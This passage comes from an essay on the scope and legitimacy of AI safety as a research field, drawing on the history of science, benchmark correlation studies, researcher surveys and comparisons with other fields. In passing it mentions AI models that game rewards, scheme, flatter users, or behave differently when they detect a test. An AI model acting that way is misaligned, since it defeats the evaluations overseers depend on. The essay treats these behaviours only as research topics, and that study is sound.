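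Conferences seem to have become much more open to safety papers since then, judging by the surge that Silva counted. This weakens the case for a journal for alignment research in general, but less so for theorems and philosophical arguments, which conference reviewers still find hard to categorize. Isolation also looks less likely if the new journal recruits reviewers from neighboring disciplines, as planned, and lets any researcher volunteer to review a paper. A statistician paid $1,000 to read one alignment paper closely may learn more about the field than from years of attending the same conferences as alignment researchers.

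### One paper, three sets of standards

Bringing in reviewers from several disciplines creates a new difficulty, because they look for different things. Wang and Huang's paper on reward hacking as an equilibrium illustrates the problem. An economist would notice that its main theorem follows from a model published in 1991. A computer scientist would ask for experiments, which the paper lacks. A philosopher would ask where the "true" weights on each quality come from. Each could recommend rejection for a sound reason that has no bearing on the paper's most useful part, its predictions about which qualities an AI will neglect.

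Suppose a good paper has a 70% chance of satisfying each of three reviewers from different disciplines, independently of the others. If the editor requires all three to approve, the paper has a 34% chance of acceptance. If two are enough, the chance rises to 78%. But a majority vote is a bad rule when the dissenting reviewer is a mathematician who says the proof is wrong. It would be better for the editor to ask each reviewer about the part they know, treat an error in any part as decisive, and ignore complaints that the paper isn't what the reviewer's discipline usually publishes. Few editors understand all three disciplines well enough to tell an error from a complaint about taste.

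The Alignment Journal simplifies review by judging a paper on whether alignment researchers need to read it. The economics in a paper doesn't have to be new, because the journal explicitly accepts good translations of known ideas into a new field. This policy is probably right for readers, but it is less attractive to the economist who wrote the paper. The journal doesn't let authors publish the same work anywhere else, so a young economist with a good theorem about AI has to choose between reaching the readers who could use it and publishing in an economics journal that might help them get tenure.

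## Whether breadth helps or harms the field's legitimacy

A field has legitimacy when people accept it as a source of knowledge, and AI safety needs that acceptance from three groups. Other researchers show it by citing the field's results and building on them. A young economist who publishes in an alignment journal is counting on other economists to come to accept AI safety as a proper subject. Universities and funders show acceptance by providing jobs and grants, and the public and governments show it by believing the field's experts and acting on their advice.

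A field can gain legitimacy with one group but not others. In the early 19th century, the Edinburgh phrenologist George Combe successfully lobbied for rehabilitation programs in prisons, while the city's anatomists refused to treat him as a scientist. Similarly, donors were funding AI safety and governments were setting up institutes for it while many professors still thought it eccentric. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

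A broad definition of AI safety could help the field's legitimacy among professors by giving more of them a reason to join, but hurt it among government ministers, who may not know whom to consult.

### How scientists draw the line

*Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) examines how scientists persuade the public that some people are scientists and others aren't. In what Gieryn called boundary-work, scientists emphasize features of science that make it compare favorably with somebody else's activity. They do this to expand into territory that another profession claims, to keep rivals out, or to protect their independence.

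The Victorian physicist John Tyndall tried to expand science's authority by describing science differently depending on the rival. When clergymen credited national prayers with curing the Prince of Wales of typhoid in 1871, Tyndall contrasted prayer with science's useful, observable facts. But many people in Britain thought practical mechanics had built the steam engines without any help from scientists, so Tyndall emphasized pure theory when he compared scientists with mechanics. Edinburgh's anatomists defined science in a way that excluded a rival, the phrenologist George Combe. They argued that only trained specialists could judge claims about the brain, while Combe told his audiences to observe nature for themselves. Combe didn't get the university's chair of logic, and phrenologists couldn't form a section of the British Association for the Advancement of Science.

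A 1982 panel of the US National Academy of Sciences separated basic research from technology to protect scientists' independence. It was arguing that universities weren't to blame for the Soviet Union's acquisition of military technology. The same panel blurred the distinction when it reminded legislators that technology depends on basic research. Gieryn doesn't accuse any of these people of bad faith, because science is both practical and theoretical.

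AI safety researchers do boundary-work too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition would expand the field to include research on bias and privacy. The researcher who described their work as alignment and "not that crazy safety stuff" was distancing it from related work with a bad reputation. The AI Alignment Forum admits people who have earned its existing members' trust, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough for admission.

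Boundary-work helps explain why people argue so hard over a definition, but it can't show who is right. The anatomists who rejected phrenology had careers to protect, but they were also right that the shape of a skull doesn't reveal a person's character.

### Does the field need a paradigm?

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a mature science has a paradigm, a set of past achievements that shows researchers which problems to work on and what a good solution looks like. Before a science has a paradigm, rival schools argue about the basics. People in AI safety sometimes call the field "pre-paradigmatic". A critic can go further and say that a subject with no shared core isn't yet a field.

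For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found them more divided than an outsider might expect. Seven broadly accepted the usual story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. When asked about the community's mistakes, some named its support for the leading AI companies and others its calls for a pause in development.

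Breadth can't be the cause of these disagreements, because everyone McLean interviewed already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Limiting the field to people like them would leave the disputes in place. Limiting it to technical work would still leave a wide range of topics. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, in 20 categories.

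The usual reply to the Kuhnian argument is that Kuhn was describing single sciences, such as optics, and that fields organized around a problem work differently. Public health includes epidemic modelers, sewer designers and researchers who study why patients stop taking their pills, and nobody expects them to share a paradigm. Kuhn also said that he arrived at the idea of a paradigm partly because he was struck by how much social scientists disagreed about legitimate problems and methods. Social scientists have long had university departments despite this, so a field can gain academic acceptance without a paradigm.

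That reply rebuts the demand for a single theory, but a field organized around a problem still needs some way to tell whether the problem is getting smaller. Public health researchers from different backgrounds can all look at death rates, but AI safety researchers have no comparable number. They have agreed on some of the questions, which Singapore AISI calls "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers", but that doesn't mean they agree on what would answer them.

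### When a safety score measures general ability

A wide label also makes it easier to pass off ordinary AI development as safety work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, tested whether this was happening with benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and calculated the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that they are reversed. A higher safety score always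 means a safer result.

| What the test is meant to measure | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Knowing everyday moral rules | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answering questions used in oversight research | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
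| Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests correlated closely with general ability. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5%. A company could therefore raise its scores on those safety tests just by training a bigger model. A bigger model would also tend to flatter users more and know more about weapons.

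The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matches their accuracy. But the first gets 0.09 on the Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, and the second gets 0.24, because the formula also rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores on a language test had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone.

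"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" describes three ways that capability work comes to count as safety work. People assume that anything from a famous safety team is safety research, companies want good publicity, and researchers word grant applications to suit the funder. The paper proposes defining safety research, within machine learning, as work on goals that can be empirically separated from general capability.

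These results are a good reason to distrust a company that announces progress on safety because its new model scores higher on TruthfulQA. They are weaker evidence about whole areas of research. Scalable oversight looks bad here because its researchers use hard question sets like QuALITY, but an oversight experiment tests whether a supervisor who can't answer the questions can still get reliable answers from a model, which the model's own score doesn't measure. (Ren and colleagues reply that, in practice, much of this work ends up aimed at better scores.) A property can also matter for safety and improve with capability, in which case it makes sense to spend safety money elsewhere. The models in the study are also now old.

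The study also doesn't support narrowing the field. Tests of social bias, which narrower definitions of AI safety tend to leave out, mostly had low correlations with capability. Tests of alignment with human preferences, which sound much closer to the field's core, had high ones. A funder who wanted to keep out disguised capability work would do better to ask how strongly a benchmark correlates with capability than to restrict which topics count as safety. This check won't work for research that has no benchmark, such as an economist's theorem about liability.

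Independent checking would catch some safetywashing. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited a replication, outside audit or external attack test of its main claim. The lack of cited replications is weak evidence of a problem, because replications usually come after a paper is published. Navaie also coded all ten papers alone and had no comparison group from the rest of AI research. A larger study, with a second coder, is in progress. Counting how many papers from several years ago have since been independently checked would be more informative.

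### One movement's field?

Some critics think AI safety has been too narrow. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) gives the most detailed account of how the field's core community formed. It describes this group as an epistemic community, meaning one with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and traces its ideas to effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

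"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" examines four places where the community sustains itself: web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. It gives the example of an imaginary computer science student who joins a club that reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. The student then realizes that the same community is shaping what companies, journalists and governments think about AI. Money helped this influence spread faster. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through a fund that closed later that year when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community carried on without it.

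Ahmed and colleagues show how moral commitments, career advice and research can reinforce one another within a community, but not how much of AI safety that community makes up. They chose four places where it is strong, and deliberately left parallel groups such as AI ethics for others to study. Someone who improves the robustness of image classifiers may never have visited the community's forums. The paper's claim that the overlapping groups form one coherent community also needs qualifying in light of McLean's interviews, although people can share habits and friends while disagreeing about a great deal.

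Silva draws on a harsher critique that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres published in 2024. They connect the movement's leading thinkers and organizations to a second wave of eugenics through a "bundle" of seven ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a milder 2023 editorial in *Science*, *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions around them.

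An idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed much of the mathematics of correlation, were eugenicists, and researchers of every political persuasion still use correlation. Likewise, the validity of a proof about debate between AI systems doesn't depend on its author's views about the far future. Origins matter more when a result depends on values. In Jones's model of safety spending, for example, counting future generations nearly doubles the recommended amount. A reader has good reason to ask who decided to count them, and whether people with other values would have studied a different problem.

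The movement's dominance also has a fairly innocent explanation. Transformer, whose main funder belongs to the same network, points out that effective altruists took up the subject early and worked on it almost alone for about a decade. They could not easily have shared the work with economists and sociologists who weren't interested.

But a small circle of researchers makes errors harder to catch, whatever its origin. Transformer describes researchers who live, work and socialize with one another and with their funders, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. It also quotes a group who compare research on scheming AI to the ape-language studies of 50 years ago, when scientists' hopes influenced what they thought they saw. The best answer to that comparison is a careful experiment. Højmark and colleagues, for example, first checked their measure of reward-seeking on models they had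 trained to please a known target.

The critics also have an insularity problem. Ahmed and colleagues' study appeared in a journal issue that included a paper co-written by Torres. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors believe that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. Even if they are right, computer scientists can easily overlook a critique published elsewhere.

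### What researchers think of the field

Surveys suggest that AI researchers mostly accept AI safety as a subject but are less sure about its claims. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 54% of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in AI. 57% thought it harder than other problems, but respondents generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on.

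For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine-learning experience. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. Only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Only about 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, so concern about catastrophe extends well beyond the movement that Ahmed and colleagues describe. But only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and those who found the subject silly may have been the least likely to reply.

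Many respondents didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety. Field's summary reports that 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which can't be right, because the detailed results show that 37% knew at least a little about it. Even 37% is low for one of the best-known arguments in AI safety. The least concerned respondents tended to know the least, and Field concludes that better explanations would help. They might, but people who find a subject unconvincing also tend to stop reading about it, so the survey can't show whether ignorance causes the lack of concern.

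Neither survey covers economists or philosophers. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviews with 17. It classifies their work as technical, sociotechnical, governance or normative (the category nearest to philosophy). Seventy-seven of the 93 identified with more than one research area. Technical researchers reported significantly less collaboration across disciplines than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. Recruiting was mostly through a conference meant to bring the disciplines together, so the gap may well be larger among researchers who don't attend such events.

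Normative researchers rated a lack of collaborators as a bigger obstacle to studies with human participants than any other group did. There were only ten of them, too few for the statistical comparisons, but their rating fits Wei Dai's account of alignment teams without philosophers.

In the interviews, one doctoral student whose advisor mainly wanted better benchmark scores planned to slip socially oriented work into what would look like an ordinary AI thesis. A theoretical researcher avoided studying human participants for fear that colleagues would dismiss the work as "woman" research. Another interviewee thought the prejudice was mutual, with AI safety people doubting that traditional academics had produced much good work.

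Students are keen to enter the field. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to alignment with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. This growth is a sign of good jobs as well as interest, and professors may be slower than students to accept the field as legitimate.

### What one discipline can't show

The best argument for breadth is that no single discipline can establish that an AI system is safe. Navaie points out that safety researchers have to show that a system won't do something, even when people try to make it do so. Most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, and one good demonstration is enough for that.

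Testing alone can't easily show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. Navaie mentions commercial aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. If a system runs for n hours without failing, and the hours are independent, its hourly failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Meeting aviation's standard this way would require 3 billion hours, or over 300,000 years, without a failure. Aircraft engineers therefore also rely on backup systems, known physics and analysis of how each part can break. AI developers have much less of this to rely on, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in tests than in use. Navaie proposes adopting the principle that worse possible failures demand stronger evidence, not the aviation figure itself.

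Even a perfect technical test would leave out the people who use the system. Suppose a hospital's AI recommends the wrong dose in 2% of cases, and its developer assumes that nurses will catch nine in ten of these errors. Two patients in a thousand would then get the wrong dose. If the nurses come to trust the system and catch only half, ten in a thousand would, with the same software. Bo and colleagues describe a real precedent, in which computer scientists built tools to explain AI decisions, assuming that explanations would help people work with AI. Later experiments found that the explanations could make people rely on AI too much and make worse decisions.

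An economist would add that the hospital may cut the nurses' checking time once the system seems reliable. A philosopher would ask who agreed to two wrong doses in a thousand, and whether it matters if most of those doses go to one group of patients. If any of these people is missing, the safety case has a gap the others may not notice.

This argument shows that safety needs several disciplines, but not that they must belong to one field. Metallurgists and psychologists both help keep aircraft safe, though most of them wouldn't consider each other colleagues. They can work separately because aviation regulators require both kinds of work and combine them. AI has no regulator with a comparable role, so for now researchers have to do more of the combining themselves, which is easier in a shared field.

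Breadth in name only won't make the field more legitimate. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which researchers add a token study with human participants to make technical work look more valid. Adding a token economist or philosopher to a grant application would be no better. Real collaboration also costs money. One interviewee had to abandon a study of people using AI that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a typical computational paper at under $1,000.

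### Climate science, bioethics and cybernetics

Other broad fields have faced the same problem. Climate science and bioethics won lasting acceptance, while cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was famous in the 1950s and then largely broke up.

| Field | Shared data | Institutions | Shared methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate science | Decades of temperature and carbon dioxide records | Weather services, and an intergovernmental panel since 1988 | Physical models whose results other disciplines can use |
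| Bioethics | Individual cases, some of them notorious | Ethics review boards and hospital committees | A few common principles, but no common theory |
| Cybernetics | Very little | Famous conferences, few departments | A vocabulary of feedback and information |
| AI safety | Incident reports, and tests of models that soon go out of date | Government institutes, a new journal, mostly private money | Safety cases and model evaluations, in parts of the field |

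AI safety has copied its institutions most directly from climate science. The International AI Safety Report resembles the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites both that report and a preliminary report that a United Nations scientific panel on AI issued on July 1, 2026. But the AI reports don't rest on comparable evidence. Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, 30 years before governments set up the climate panel. Physicists can also turn emissions into degrees of warming, which economists can turn into estimates of damage. Economists who study AI catastrophe have no such number from computer scientists, which is why Jones had to make up the extinction risk.

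Bioethics is the better comparison. Philosophers, doctors, lawyers and theologians built the field without agreeing on a moral theory. Its standing owes much to scandal and law. In 1972 Americans learned that government researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease. Congress responded in 1974 with a law that made ethics review boards standard in American medical research and led to the Belmont Report, which set out three principles for research on human subjects. Hospitals and universities then needed people who could review the ethics of research.

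AI safety could gain acceptance in the same way if governments required an independent safety review before a company released a powerful model. Researchers from several disciplines would share a task, and their disagreements about theory would matter less. However, critics have long accused bioethicists of becoming too comfortable with the hospitals and drug companies that pay them, and AI safety already has the same problem even though it lacks the legal role that bioethics has.

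Cybernetics looks most like what AI safety's critics fear. Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948, and Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which he was still warning about the dominance of machines. From 1946 to 1953, mathematicians, neurologists and anthropologists met at a series of conferences to discuss feedback in everything from thermostats to families. They had a vocabulary that fitted every subject, but no particular problem that they all needed to solve. In a clear case of boundary-work, John McCarthy later said that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics.

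AI safety has a better reason to stay together than cybernetics had, because harm from AI will remain a problem whatever happens to the field's vocabulary. It could still break up if machine-learning conferences absorbed robustness and economics journals absorbed the models of AI races. That wouldn't necessarily be a failure, since engineers still use feedback even though cybernetics faded as a field. The work most at risk would be what no single discipline would take on, such as combining test results, human studies and incentives into one safety case.

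### Factions in the news

The public mostly encounters AI safety as a debate. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide to the people involved that the American broadcaster NPR published in September 2026, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two opposing sides. Its illustration groups Timnit Gebru, Geoffrey Hinton and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li with Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the White House AI adviser David Sacks and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The guide shows how one news organization presents the subject, not whom the public trusts. Still, if readers need a guide to the factions, they probably don't see AI safety as a body of experts with findings to report.

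Campaigners add to public confusion about the field. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses an attack by a man who had reportedly posted in an online chat group run by the campaign organization PauseAI, which condemned the violence. The article argues that a technical community focused on existential risk raised the alarm before building a broad public coalition. Researchers can't control who takes up their warnings, but people who have never read a safety paper may judge the research by its most extreme supporters.

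Companies add to the field's legitimacy problem when they warn of catastrophe while selling the product. Transformer calls this "safety-washing", though Ren and colleagues use the word differently. Executives say AI could do terrible harm, then present their own company as the responsible one that must build it first. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *AI's existential crisis*, argue that the public should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that issue such warnings. People who distrust the companies may also come to distrust independent researchers who give similar warnings for better reasons.

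Breadth helps the field's legitimacy because a company has more trouble speaking for a field that also includes people who study discrimination and corporate liability. But it also makes "AI safety expert" a nearly useless description. Someone with that title might be able to explain how to attack an image classifier, how to write a liability rule, or whether a machine can have intentions, but is unlikely to be an authority on all three. A minister deciding whether a hospital may use a new model would do better to ask for someone who has measured how nurses respond to the model's mistakes.
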